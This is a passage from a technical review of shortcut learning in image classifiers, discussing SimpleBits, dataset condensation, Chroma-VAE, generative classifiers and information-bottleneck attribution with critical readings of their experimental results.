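The evidence in all four cases is a set of sample pictures. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe the removal as almost complete, but they did not measure it. They could have trained another network to name the garment from the simplified image. There are ten kinds of garment, so an accuracy near 10% would suggest that little information about the garment was left. Inspection by eye is a weaker test, because a network can pick up traces too faint for people to see.

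The distractors in these datasets (noise, photographs and garments) also all take longer codes than the digits, so removing them shortens the code a great deal. The traces of colour in the blended images fit this account, since erasing a smooth tint would hardly have shortened the code. A harder test would keep the side-by-side images but make the garment the label and the digit the distractor. Another would plant a distractor with a very short code, such as a flat coloured band. Until someone runs tests like these, the pictures support the fairly narrow claim that SimpleBits removes distractors that take long codes.

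These experiments provide even less evidence about shortcuts, which do lower the classification loss. The objective does not penalise a feature for being unintended, and the loss on the original images may even favour the shortcut. If ordinary training on photographs of cows would push a classifier towards using the grass, the simplified images must push it the same way to score well. If the garments had matched the digits 95% of the time, the simplifier might have kept the garments and erased the digits.

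The stripes illustrate a related difficulty. A vertical stripe reveals its direction at any point along its length, so the image repeats the same cue many times. SimpleBits kept only the tips of the vertical stripes and apparently removed the horizontal stripes altogether. This is enough for the task, because the stripes must be vertical if there are tips and horizontal if there are none. But a viewer who saw only the simplified images of horizontal stripes could not tell what the task was.

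The tips are sufficient for classification, but the experiment doesn't show that they are necessary, so the classifier may also use other parts of the stripes. SimpleBits also trained it to do well on the original images, where any part of the full stripes would be enough to identify the class. This hardly matters for stripes, since every part of a stripe is a core feature. It would matter a lot if the redundant cues were a cow and a meadow, because only the cow is a core feature.

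Simplification during training can still favour a core feature over a shortcut. SimpleBits builds on a broader framework from *Teaching with Commentaries* (2020), in which one network learns to supply extra information that helps another learn. In one experiment this information was a mask over each image. The researchers replaced the backgrounds of bird photographs with other scenes, so that the background predicted the species in the training data but not in the test data. The learned masks mostly selected the bird, and networks trained with them performed better on the test data.

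This encouraging result doesn't carry over directly to SimpleBits. A mask only selects regions of the image, whereas code length also depends on how much detail they contain, so only code length puts feathers at a disadvantage. The networks that learned from the masks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which may have made birds easy to recognise from the start.

### Accuracy against bits on ordinary images

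Ordinary datasets don't identify which image content is superfluous, so Schirrmeister and colleagues varied the penalty per bit and recorded how much accuracy fell at each level of simplification. With no penalty, SimpleBits amounts to ordinary training. When the penalty is high enough, the simplifier turns every image black and the classifier has nothing to learn from. They ran the experiment on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10. For each penalty, they measured the accuracy of the classifier trained with the simplifier, the same classifier after further training on simplified images, and a new classifier trained from scratch on simplified images alone.

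Accuracy fell as the images became simpler, and it fell more steeply on complex datasets such as CIFAR-10 than on simple ones. The simplified CIFAR-10 images had shorter codes and also took up less storage as PNG files. New networks learned from heavily simplified images at about the same speed as from lightly simplified ones.

Schirrmeister and colleagues offer two explanations for the steeper fall on CIFAR-10. Its photographs may contain little redundant information, so compression soon removes something useful. Or the irrelevant variation in the photographs may help training, as random shifts and added noise do, by forcing the network to learn to ignore it. The second explanation is plausible because the retrained classifiers were tested on original images, and a network trained only on birds without branches, for example, has had no training in ignoring branches.

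What an auditor can conclude depends on which explanation is correct, and the curves alone are not enough to tell. If the first is correct, a simplified CIFAR-10 image lacks features that a normal classifier could use, and some of those might be shortcuts. If the second is correct, the image might contain everything relevant to the label despite the drop in accuracy.

Three simpler ways of reducing the bits served as baselines:

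- The first trained a simplifier to shorten the code while staying close to the original image in squared error, without using the label.
- The second blurred the images by varying amounts.
- The third compressed them as JPEG files at various quality levels.

Networks trained on any of these images did better than chance, but they were less accurate than networks trained on SimpleBits images of the same code length. The first baseline is the most informative because it minimised the same Glow code length as SimpleBits, whereas blurring and JPEG have no particular connection to Glow and so start at a disadvantage. Its weaker result suggests that the classification losses help SimpleBits keep information that predicts the label, rather than just smooth the image. That information can still come from a shortcut, however, and the comparison does not test whether it did.

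### Candidate shortcuts in CIFAR-10

When the price of bits was high, colour disappeared from most CIFAR-10 images but stayed in some, such as the green of a frog or the blue sky around a plane. Schirrmeister and colleagues looked through the simplified images for features that might be shortcuts and picked out four:

| Predicted class | Feature that stayed |
|---|---|
| Car | Red texture |
| Plane | Blue colour |
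| Horse | Red-brown texture |
| Ship | Dark lower half and bright upper half |

For each feature, they show two images the network classified correctly and two it got wrong. When an image of something other than a plane keeps its blue after simplification and the network classifies it as a plane, it is easy to believe that the blue caused the mistake.

These examples are hand-picked, though, and four pictures per feature are too few to show how often the mistake occurs. Other images lost their colour, which suggests that the blue survived because it helped with the label, and not just because a smooth blue area takes few bits to encode.

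Whether all four are shortcuts is debatable. The sky is clearly separate from the plane, but a red-brown coat is part of the horse, and the people who set the task might accept it as one cue among several. Using red paint to recognize a car is harder to defend because most people would want the classifier to recognize grey cars equally well.

Schirrmeister and colleagues call the features "potentially spurious" and recommend further work on whether they affect normally trained classifiers. As a first check, one could divide existing photographs of birds and ships by how blue they are and compare how often an ordinary classifier labels each group "plane". Even a large difference would not be conclusive, since blue photographs may differ in other ways, such as containing more open sky with a small object in the middle. Recolouring the same photograph would be a better test.

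### Condensing a dataset to a few simple images

SimpleBits can also simplify a whole dataset at once. Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, replaces thousands of training images with a few synthetic ones, sometimes just one per class, so that a network trained on them does nearly as well as possible. The condensed dataset may fit on a single page, which makes it attractive for inspection.

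Schirrmeister and colleagues started from a condensation method called gradient matching. It adjusts the synthetic images $X_{\text{syn}}$ until they push a classifier's parameters in the same direction as the real images of that class do. To this they added the price on bits:

$$L_{\text{syn}} = D\left(\nabla_\theta\, l(f(X_{\text{orig}}), y),\; \nabla_\theta\, l(f(X_{\text{syn}}), y)\right) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \sum_{x \in X_{\text{syn}}} -\log p_G(x).$$

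The distance $D$ compares the directions of the two gradients layer by layer. The approximation given earlier for the training step contains almost the same comparison. The main difference is that each simplified image in the first version of SimpleBits starts from one original image, while a condensed image represents an entire class.

On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the condensed images could be encoded in much less space with little loss of accuracy. The images with shorter codes looked smoother, so the fine patterns that condensation normally produces weren't needed. Schirrmeister and colleagues also used condensed images to help a network retain earlier tasks as it learned SVHN, MNIST and a third digit dataset in turn. Sets with about a ninth of the bits per dimension worked about as well as the originals.

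These curves are flatter than those for single images, but the comparison is less favourable than it looks. Condensing a dataset to one image per class already discards most of what a network could learn, so the penalty on bits has little useful information left to remove.

The medical test used MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays. One task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, and the other was to identify the patient's sex. Doctors already know the visible signs of both. The condensed images for the two classes of each task looked very similar, so Schirrmeister and colleagues overlaid them in different colours to bring out the differences. The image for effusion had a larger white area at the bottom of the lung, where the fluid would collect. The image for female patients had slightly smaller lungs, which matches known anatomy.

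Both findings are sensible, and they show that the method can recover a medically meaningful feature without guidance on where it appears. But the viewers expected these findings, whereas someone examining a condensed X-ray for an unknown shortcut would have to decide which of several faint differences matters. A metal token like the one in Zech and colleagues' study would be especially easy to lose, because its position varies and one image has to represent the whole class.

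### What condensation does to shortcuts

The pictures from SimpleBits don't settle whether condensation keeps shortcuts. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, measured this for several condensation methods, including DSA, whose gradient-matching loss SimpleBits adopts. They condensed two versions of each dataset, one with a shortcut and one without. They then trained networks on the condensed images and compared the networks' accuracy on test images where the shortcut no longer helped.

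In a variant of Colored MNIST, each of the ten digits has its own colour in 95% of the training images. Ordinary training on the full biased set gave accuracy only about 4 percentage points lower than training on the unbiased version. After condensation to ten images per class, the gap was more than 50 points with every method tested. Results were similar for garments placed on backgrounds such as a bamboo forest.

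One reason is the small number of images. If 5% of the images break the colour rule, ten images drawn at random have a 60% chance of containing no exception. Condensed images are optimised rather than drawn at random, but the majority still dominates the averages they have to match. Networks also learn colour easily, so including it is a quick way to make a small training set effective.

The control experiments suggest that the small size of the condensed datasets accounts for much of the drop in accuracy. Training on ten randomly chosen real images per class gave 17.4% accuracy, compared with 27.3% for DSA. With fifty images per class, the random sample gave 27.2% and DSA gave 68.5%. So condensation amplified the shortcut compared with the full dataset, but DSA preserved more of the digit's shape than a random sample of the same size did.

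A shortcut based on image quality behaved differently. In a version of CIFAR-10 where each class had its own kind of damage, such as noise or blur, the shortcut did more harm in ordinary training than after condensation. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because condensation mixes many images together, which cancels out noise and blurs everything anyway. The difference may also be partly because networks trained on ten condensed images per class got only about a third of the test images right, so they had less accuracy to lose. Still, the pattern matches what we would expect from code length, with colour kept and fine noise discarded. Adding SimpleBits' penalty on bits would probably strengthen this pattern, although Cui and colleagues did not test that combination.

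They found a way to reduce the amplification. Images that follow the shortcut tend to lie close together in a suitable network's internal representation, so the method gives less weight to images in crowded regions before condensing. The table shows how this affects DSA's accuracy on coloured digits.

| Training images that break the colour rule | 10 per class | 10 per class, reweighted | 50 per class | 50 per class, reweighted |
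|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.5% | 76.7% | 14.5% | 81.4% |
| 2% | 16.8% | 75.3% | 30.9% | 83.0% |
| 5% | 27.3% | 91.9% | 68.5% | 94.0% |

This relies on the assumption that whatever makes images cluster in that representation is the feature to play down. Lin and colleagues' result applies here too. On a dataset where colour was the intended feature, the same reweighting could suppress it.

Repairing the condensed set afterwards was much less successful. With another condensation method and fifty images per class, accuracy on the coloured digits was 23.8%. A training technique designed to counter shortcuts raised it to 53.7%, while ordinary training on the full dataset gives more than 85%. The condensed set no longer contained any digits in unusual colours, so none of its images could contradict the colour rule. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) also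 addresses this problem, and includes tests in which a digit's background colour is strongly tied to its label and condensation keeps as little as 0.17% of the training set.

Amplification makes shortcuts easier to find, because the link between sevens and green is very hard to overlook when every seven in the condensed set is green. But the condensed set exaggerates how much a normally trained classifier depends on that link, since that classifier lost only about 4 points. You also can't tell from the condensed set whether the colour rule held for 95% of the original images or for all of them.

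### Which network the pictures describe

The simplifier and the classifier in SimpleBits train together and affect what each other learns, so the simplified images reflect both the dataset and that particular training run. A hospital might want to audit a pneumonia classifier that it already uses. That classifier learned from the original X-rays, probably has a different design, and may rely on details that the simplifier removed before its own classifier could learn them. If a dataset contains redundant cues, as the striped images do, a second run might also keep a different cue.

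Images condensed from the same dataset can look very different for two networks. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann, 2025) condenses datasets for large networks that have already learned general visual features without labels. It leaves each network unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its features. The method makes one synthetic image per class. At each step it draws a random linear classifier and adjusts the synthetic images so that training on them would change the classifier in the same direction as training on the real images. With features from the DINO-v2 network, the synthetic images gave 75.0% accuracy on the thousand classes of ImageNet, compared with 83.0% for the full 1.3 million images.

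They applied the method to Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds. In the training images every bulldog is in a forest, every corgi in a desert, every dachshund on a mountain and every labrador in snow, and the test images swap these backgrounds. After training on all the real images, the classifier reached 78.1% test accuracy on DINO-v2 features and 35.8% on features from another network, MoCo-v3. The condensed images matched this difference, as those made with DINO-v2 contained abstract but recognisable dogs, while only the backgrounds were clear in those made with MoCo-v3.

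This is better evidence than SimpleBits has for its CIFAR-10 candidates, because the test measured what happened when the background changed. But the pictures make MoCo-v3 look more dependent on the background than it was. Every test background belonged to a different breed in training, so a rule that used only the background would have scored 0%, while random guessing would have scored 25%. The classifier scored 35.8%, so it must have been getting some information from the dogs, even though Cazenavette and colleagues found that a person could make out almost no trace of them in the pictures.

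How legible the images are also depends on choices largely unrelated to the classifier. Cazenavette and colleagues build each image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel up to 256 × 256, starting with the coarsest. When the same network did the condensing and the classifying, removing this construction lowered average accuracy on a hundred ImageNet classes only from 87.2% to 85.7%, but the images filled with fine patterns and became much less coherent. Two condensed sets can therefore be almost equally good for training even if a viewer can make sense of only one. The penalty on bits in SimpleBits has a similar smoothing effect, so a clean-looking image is partly a product of the method.

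No replication or direct successor of SimpleBits seems to have appeared by October 2026. Its main claims about distractors are therefore based on images from one team, and nobody has reported how much those images vary between runs.

The mismatch with a deployed model disappears if people deploy the classifier that produced the explanation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) takes this approach, though it selects parts of the image instead of rewriting it. The network learns to output both its answer and a small part of the input that is enough to produce the same answer. With patches of 2 × 2 pixels, it selected an average of 4.26% of the image for MNIST and 22.93% for CIFAR-10. The selected patches passed the paper's test of faithfulness about nine times out of ten on both datasets. Accuracy dropped by 0.34 percentage points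 on MNIST and 4.54 on CIFAR-10, so compression again reduced accuracy more for photographs than for digits.

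## Experiments with planted shortcuts: which features a limited code keeps

Unlike the distractors that Schirrmeister and colleagues planted, a shortcut helps predict the label. Yang and colleagues planted one in photographs of faces to see what a network stores when its code is small. They then built Chroma-VAE, which is designed to confine the shortcut to one part of an image's code.

### A blue patch on photographs of faces

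Yang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to tell whether the person in a photograph is blond, using celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. They had added a blue patch of 10 × 10 pixels to 90% of the blond training images, and apparently to none of the others. They then froze the classifier and trained a decoder to rebuild each photograph from its hidden layer. Because the decoder could not affect the classifier, the rebuilt photographs reflect what the classifier had kept. The patch came out sharp, but the faces were poor likenesses. Faces with the patch were the worst and tended to come out as the same generic face.

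The next experiment compared networks with a hidden layer of 4, 32 or 128 units. It used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most raise a network's output. The smaller the layer, the more the heat map concentrated on the patch. Yang and colleagues see this as support for their view that networks favor shortcuts because shortcuts have short codes.

The evidence about layer size is thin: heat maps for one photograph from three networks. The number of units also can't explain why the networks relied more on the patch than on the hair. Storing whether the patch is present takes at most one bit, as does storing whether the person is blond once the network has determined it, so even four units have room for both. The networks probably relied more on the patch because they learned to detect it sooner, leaving little error to drive learning about hair.

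Three test sets show how strongly the ordinary classifier relied on the patch. It was right on 99.83% of images when every blond person had the patch, 90.90% when nobody had it, and 4.45% when everyone except the blond people had it. Most of the 90.90% comes from an imbalance between the classes, so it is weak evidence that the classifier had also learned hair colour. Blond people have no patch in either of the last two tests, so if these tests use the same photographs, the classifier recognises the same blond people in both. Those people make up at most 4.45% of the images, because that is the classifier's total accuracy on the third test. At least 86% of the images must then show people who aren't blond, and a program that always answered "not blond" would score at least 86%.

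### How Chroma-VAE divides the code

Chroma-VAE starts from a variational autoencoder, whose encoder condenses an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$. The method splits this list into two parts, $z_1$ and $z_2$. The decoder uses both to rebuild the image, while a classifier $C_1$ sees only $z_1$. All three networks train together to reduce

$$L = -\text{ELBO}(x) + \lambda\, \text{CE}\left(y,\, C_1(\mu_1(x))\right).$$

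Such models maximise the ELBO, a lower bound on the image's log probability. It rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the information in $z$. CE is the classification loss, $\mu_1(x)$ is the encoder's average value for $z_1$, and $\lambda$ compensates for the much larger reconstruction term.

Only $z_1$ receives a training signal from the label, so the features that are easiest to classify from, such as the patch, should end up there. The decoder can then reconstruct the patch from $z_1$. Storing it in $z_2$ as well would increase the penalty without improving the reconstructed image, so training gives little incentive to do so.

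*Partial reconstructions* show how information about an image is divided between $z_1$ and $z_2$. To inspect $z_1$, one keeps its values for a given image, replaces $z_2$ with random noise and runs the decoder. When this is repeated many times, whatever stays the same across the resulting pictures must come from $z_1$. Reversing the roles shows what $z_2$ contains.

For a blond celebrity with the patch, the pictures that kept $z_1$ all had the patch but showed many different faces and hair colours. Those that kept $z_2$ closely resembled the celebrity, including the blond hair, but only some had the patch.

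In the last step, Yang and colleagues discard $C_1$, freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on $z_2$ alone. They use this new classifier for prediction, because they built Chroma-VAE to reduce the harm that shortcuts do. Chroma-VAE is useful as a detector because of its partial reconstructions. They mention this use in a note on the method's social impact, but they did not test whether people could find an unknown shortcut this way.

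Detecting a shortcut from the partial reconstructions depends on how the code is divided. If $z_1$ is too large, it also stores the core feature, and on Colored MNIST the reconstructions then preserved both digit and colour. Yang and colleagues suggest adjusting the split until the reconstructions show the shortcut isolated in $z_1$, but that requires knowing the shortcut, and the final reconstructions then can't count as independent evidence for it. When the shortcut is unknown, they recommend giving $z_1$ a small share of the code, which usually worked in their experiments.

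### What the second classifier gained

On Colored MNIST with the link between colour and label reversed, ordinary training gave 17.8% accuracy and Chroma-VAE gave 72.4%. A rule based on shape can achieve at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Yang and colleagues also recoloured every training image and measured how much the code changed. The values in $z_2$ changed less than those in $z_1$, which is direct evidence that $z_2$ holds less information about colour.

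Part of that 72.4% is unrelated to shortcuts. A network trained on black-and-white digits, which could not have used colour, got only 65.6%, probably because it memorised some of the flipped labels. Chroma-VAE's best result came from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the most common label among many similar training images and so reduces the effect of wrong labels.

The larger tests each have two classes:

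| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, Chroma-VAE | Average, ordinary | Average, Chroma-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress (Dominoes) | A digit, 0 or 1 | 0.61% | 73.8% | 50.4% | 78.5% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 29.4% | 54.4% | 64.2% | 82.0% |
| Attractiveness | Smiling | 21.5% | 53.1% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| Pneumonia | Source of the X-ray | 10.3% | 57.8% | 85.0% | 59.9% |

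Each Dominoes image combines a handwritten digit with a garment. In this dataset and the two CelebA tasks, the shortcut matched the label in every training image, so methods that learn from exceptions fail. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a second network with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on Dominoes was 0.81%.

With two classes, random guessing gives 50% accuracy in every group, so a worst-group accuracy just above 50% can mean that a classifier has stopped using the shortcut without learning much else. Chroma-VAE clearly learned about garments. The evidence that it learned about pneumonia is much weaker, because random guessing would account for about 40 of the 47.5 percentage points gained. Average accuracy fell to 59.9%, so the new classifier was only moderately better than guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the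 autoencoder, which probably modelled X-rays too poorly to preserve all the signs of disease.

Class imbalance also makes the blue patch result look better than it is. In the test where only people who weren't blond had the patch, the $z_2$ classifier got 87.24% right, compared with 4.45% for ordinary training, but always answering "not blond" would have done about as well. The $z_2$ classifier's accuracy was 8.3 points lower in this test than in the one where only blond people had the patch. For a network trained without the patch, the drop was 3.5 points, so the $z_2$ classifier still seems to have responded to the patch a little more than it should.

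### When the easiest feature is the intended one

Chroma-VAE does not test whether $z_1$ contains a shortcut. It assumes that the feature easiest to encode is the one to discard. In the Dominoes training set, every coat comes with one digit and every dress with the other, so the labels are the same whether the task is to name the garment or to read the digit, and Chroma-VAE would divide the code the same way for both tasks. It put the digit in $z_1$, which was right only because Yang and colleagues had chosen the garment as the core feature. If the task had been to read digits, the $z_2$ classifier would have lost the feature it needed.

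A dataset without a shortcut should cause the same failure, because the classifier would still need features in $z_1$ to predict the label, and only core features would be available. Yang and colleagues report no such test. They note that Chroma-VAE works better when the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label, so an auditor who doesn't know whether there is a shortcut can't assume the method will help.

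The partial reconstructions are less vulnerable to this problem than the $z_2$ classifier. They would show that the digit stays fixed, and a person who knows that the task is to read digits would see nothing wrong with that. The $z_2$ classifier discards the feature without anyone judging whether it is a shortcut.

Penalizing information more heavily doesn't correct a wrong division either. Yang and colleagues multiplied the ELBO's penalty on information by a factor $\beta$, and accuracy on reversed Colored MNIST fell from 72.4% at $\beta = 1$ to 62.8% at $\beta = 10$ and 49.4% at $\beta = 100$, which is no better than guessing. They suggest that the model couldn't separate colour from shape because both are correlated with the label, and therefore with each other. A simpler contributing cause may be that the penalty applies to the whole code, so a large enough $\beta$ removes information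 about the digit as well.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited on detailed backgrounds, such as those in Waterbirds. To predict the label, $z_1$ only has to record "water", which takes one bit. But the decoder must also draw the waves and reeds, and if those details go into $z_2$, a new classifier can infer the water from them. The blue patch avoids this problem because it always looks the same, so recording its presence is enough to draw it. With detailed backgrounds, detection might be easier than mitigation, since a vague stretch of water could still appear in every picture made from $z_1$.

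### Does a generative model avoid shortcuts by itself?

Yang and colleagues found that having to reproduce the whole image did not make a model resist shortcuts when its code wasn't split, even though such a model can't ignore the core feature. On reversed Colored MNIST, an autoencoder whose classifier read the entire code got 13.2%, and a classifier trained afterwards on a finished autoencoder's code got 11.4%, both worse than the ordinary classifier.

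*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reaches the opposite conclusion with diffusion models that learn $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of an image given its class. To classify an image, the method adds random noise to it, has the model predict that noise once for each possible class, and picks the class with the smallest error averaged over many noise samples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary classifiers also trained from scratch. On CelebA hair colour it was 69.4% against 50.5%, and on tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, accuracy was 90.8% against 78.3%.

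Part of the disagreement arises because the models learn different probabilities. The two autoencoders that failed on Colored MNIST learn $p(x)$, the probability of the image alone, and a separate classifier predicts the label. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests this combination on online comments labelled as toxic or not. Adding $p(x)$ to an ordinary classifier left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, at 35.4% compared with 35.7% without it. Learning $p(x \mid y)$, the probability of the input given its label, raised worst-group accuracy to 61.4%, although average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Both papers thus find that modelling the input alone doesn't help.

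They do conflict over models of $p(x \mid y)$, because Yang and colleagues also tested an autoencoder of that kind on the blue patch, and it scored 3.95% when the patch was on the wrong people. But it scored only 61.19% with no patches, well below the score for always answering "not blond", so it had learned very little about hair. The failure of such a weak model is poor evidence against the diffusion models.

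Even a perfect model of $p(x \mid y)$ would have failed that test, however. If the features $x_i$ are independent once the class is known, and the classes are equally common, the classifier chooses according to the sign of

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid y=1)}{p(x \mid y=0)} = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{p(x_i \mid y=1)}{p(x_i \mid y=0)}.$$

Each feature gives evidence about the label, which can be measured in bits. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds have a matching background, so a mismatched background contributes $\log_2(0.95/0.05)$, or about 4.2 bits, towards the wrong answer. A good model of birds can outweigh that, so the training data favour the bird over the background. In Colored MNIST, colour contributes 3.2 bits and shape only 1.6, because of the flipped labels, so a perfect model follows the colour. If the blue patch never appears in the training data on anyone without blond hair, its evidence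 for blond hair is unlimited. The training data therefore favour the shortcut in both of the tests that Yang and colleagues used.

A toy experiment in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* supports the same conclusion. It used a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and a core feature that varied randomly around a different value for each class. When the core feature varied little, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 training examples. When the variation was four times larger, the same classifier did worse than ordinary logistic regression, both overall and on the minority group. Generative classifiers seem to rely most on whichever feature is most consistent within a class. This helps when the core features are clear, but not when a faint sign of disease appears next to a hospital token that always looks the same.

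Pretraining also complicates the Waterbirds result. The diffusion models work on images compressed by a pretrained encoder. Replacing that encoder with a linear one, fitted to each dataset separately, lowered worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 61.7%, which is still almost twice the figure for ordinary training.

### Ease of learning and length of code

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might rely on a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily the network can extract it. They generated data from two hidden features and made one of them more available by scaling it up. They then measured bias by comparing the trained network's reliance on that feature with that of the statistically best classifier.

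When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the one that was more available. With enough scaling, they did so even when it was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias, while networks without nonlinear units showed little of it.

The theoretical part of the paper covers very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the standard nonlinear unit. Let $a$ be the scale of a feature and $\mu$ the distance of its class averages from zero, in units of its spread. Under several approximations, the difference in sensitivity to the two features has the same sign as

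$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2.$$

The feature with the larger product $a\mu$ therefore has more influence. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu \approx 1.28$, and one that is right 70% of the time has $\mu \approx 0.52$, so the weaker feature needs about 2.4 times the scale to have equal influence. Real networks won't match this ratio exactly, but it shows how greater availability can make up for lower predictivity.

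In images, area has a similar effect to scale. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and a ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. On Waterbirds, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Enlarging the bird, deleting parts of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on birds in the wrong setting.

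This adds to the problem that detailed backgrounds pose for methods that measure simplicity by code length. A larger background is easier for a network to use but takes more bits to encode. The blue patch is easy to learn and takes few bits to encode, so experiments with it can't show which property matters.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, find the same gap between predictivity and availability in Waterbirds and other datasets. They treat training as a set of independent directions. For a squared-error loss, the error along direction $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $t$ is training time, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ measures how available the direction is. In their linear model, shortcuts shared by most training images have large $\lambda_i$, so the model learns them first. These shortcuts also keep a larger influence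 on the output after training, provided the images within each group vary enough.

Another way to define the cheapest feature is to count the bits needed to describe the classification rule itself. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner that minimises

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of rule $p$, $N$ is the number of training images and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's errors cost. The rule has to be described only once, while its errors cost bits on every image, so more data can justify a longer rule.

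Suppose shape determines the label and colour agrees with it 90% of the time. Encoding the labels from colour then takes 0.47 more bits per label than encoding them from shape. If the rule for shape takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the rule for colour, using shape gives a shorter total description after about 10,700 images. But more data can also favour complicated shortcuts. One dataset that Marty and colleagues built has many watermarks that identify an image's source, and a learner needs a lot of data before memorising them shortens the total description. They report that neural networks move between features in the order this account predicts. An auditor who trains a compression method on a small sample might therefore see a different feature from the one a network uses after training on the full dataset.

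### How much the architecture matters

The type of network affects which cues are easy to extract, but the published rankings conflict. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white 4 × 4 patch to images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, placing it in a different position for each class. They compared accuracy on test images with and without the patch. Vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, lost the most accuracy when the patch was missing, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. A higher learning rate increased the drop in accuracy for every type.

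The choice of cue may explain much of this. The patch looks the same in every class, so only its position indicates the label. Convolutional networks apply the same filters everywhere, which makes absolute position harder for them to use. A follow-up by Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, added shortcuts based on brightness. Transformers without positional encodings, which mark where each part of an image lies, made almost no use of the real image features. These networks have little access to position, so they probably relied on brightness.

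The ranking of convolutional and attention-based networks can reverse with a different cue. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, filled the strokes of handwritten digits with textures that predicted the digit, then tested networks on digits with the wrong texture. When the texture had been fully predictive from the start of training, a small convolutional network classified 3.2% of these digits correctly and a small attention-based network classified 48.0% correctly. When the texture had matched the digit only a quarter of the time early in training, the networks classified 63.3% and 95.4% correctly, respectively.

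Other experiments found the same preferences across architectures. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then separated the cues, for example by giving a shape from one class the colour of another, and recorded which cue the network followed. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer all followed colour on nearly every image. When colour was no longer a cue, the networks switched to size. On photographs of faces, the order of preference was ethnicity, gender and age for all three.

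Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared order to the length of the shortest program that can compute each cue. If a cue has a short program, far more settings of a network's parameters compute it, so training is more likely to reach one of those settings. On the face images, however, none of the three labelled cues fully explained the networks' 100% accuracy when the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled shortcut.

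Classifiers relied much more on a planted shortcut when it predicted the label more reliably, even when the image features stayed fixed. Park and colleagues overlaid textures on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained simple classifiers on features from seven sources, mostly pretrained networks. They then tested the classifiers on photographs whose texture belonged to another class. Average accuracy was 56.9% when the texture had matched the label only as often as chance in training, 44.9% when it had matched 75% of the time, and 11.4% when it had always matched.

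They also degraded the training images while keeping the texture fully predictive. Accuracy on the conflicting photographs was only 5.6%, lower than with intact images. Reducing the detail in an image therefore doesn't reduce reliance on a shortcut that remains readable. Breaking the link between texture and label did reduce it, but the benefit didn't last in networks trained from scratch. Accuracy on conflicting photographs was 30.5% after training with uninformative textures, and fell to 4.7% after one more pass through data in which texture predicted the label.

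## Compressing the input of a trained classifier

SimpleBits and Chroma-VAE, as described so far, train their own classifiers, but an auditor usually has one that is already trained. Post-hoc methods search each image for the least information that preserves the trained classifier's prediction. They can measure information by the bits that pass through a hidden layer, the length of the image's code under a generative model, or the number of pixels or other components kept. The choice of measure matters most when an image contains both a core feature and a shortcut, because the classifier may then need only one of them.

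### Replacing part of a hidden layer with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, place an information bottleneck inside a trained network. They choose a layer partway through, where each value still corresponds to a place in the image, and mix its output $R$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_R, \sigma_R^2).$$

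The noise has the same mean and variance as the layer's usual output, so later layers receive values of a familiar size. Each number in $R$ has its own $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the number passes unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0$ only noise gets through. The method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), adjusts these values to minimise

$$L = L_{CE} + \beta L_I,$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the classification loss for a chosen label, $L_I$ is the information passed, and $\beta$ is the price of that information.

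IBA measures the information by how far the distribution of $Z$, for this particular image, differs from that of pure noise. If a value lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the cost in bits is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 + \lambda^2 r^2 - 1}{2\ln 2}.$$

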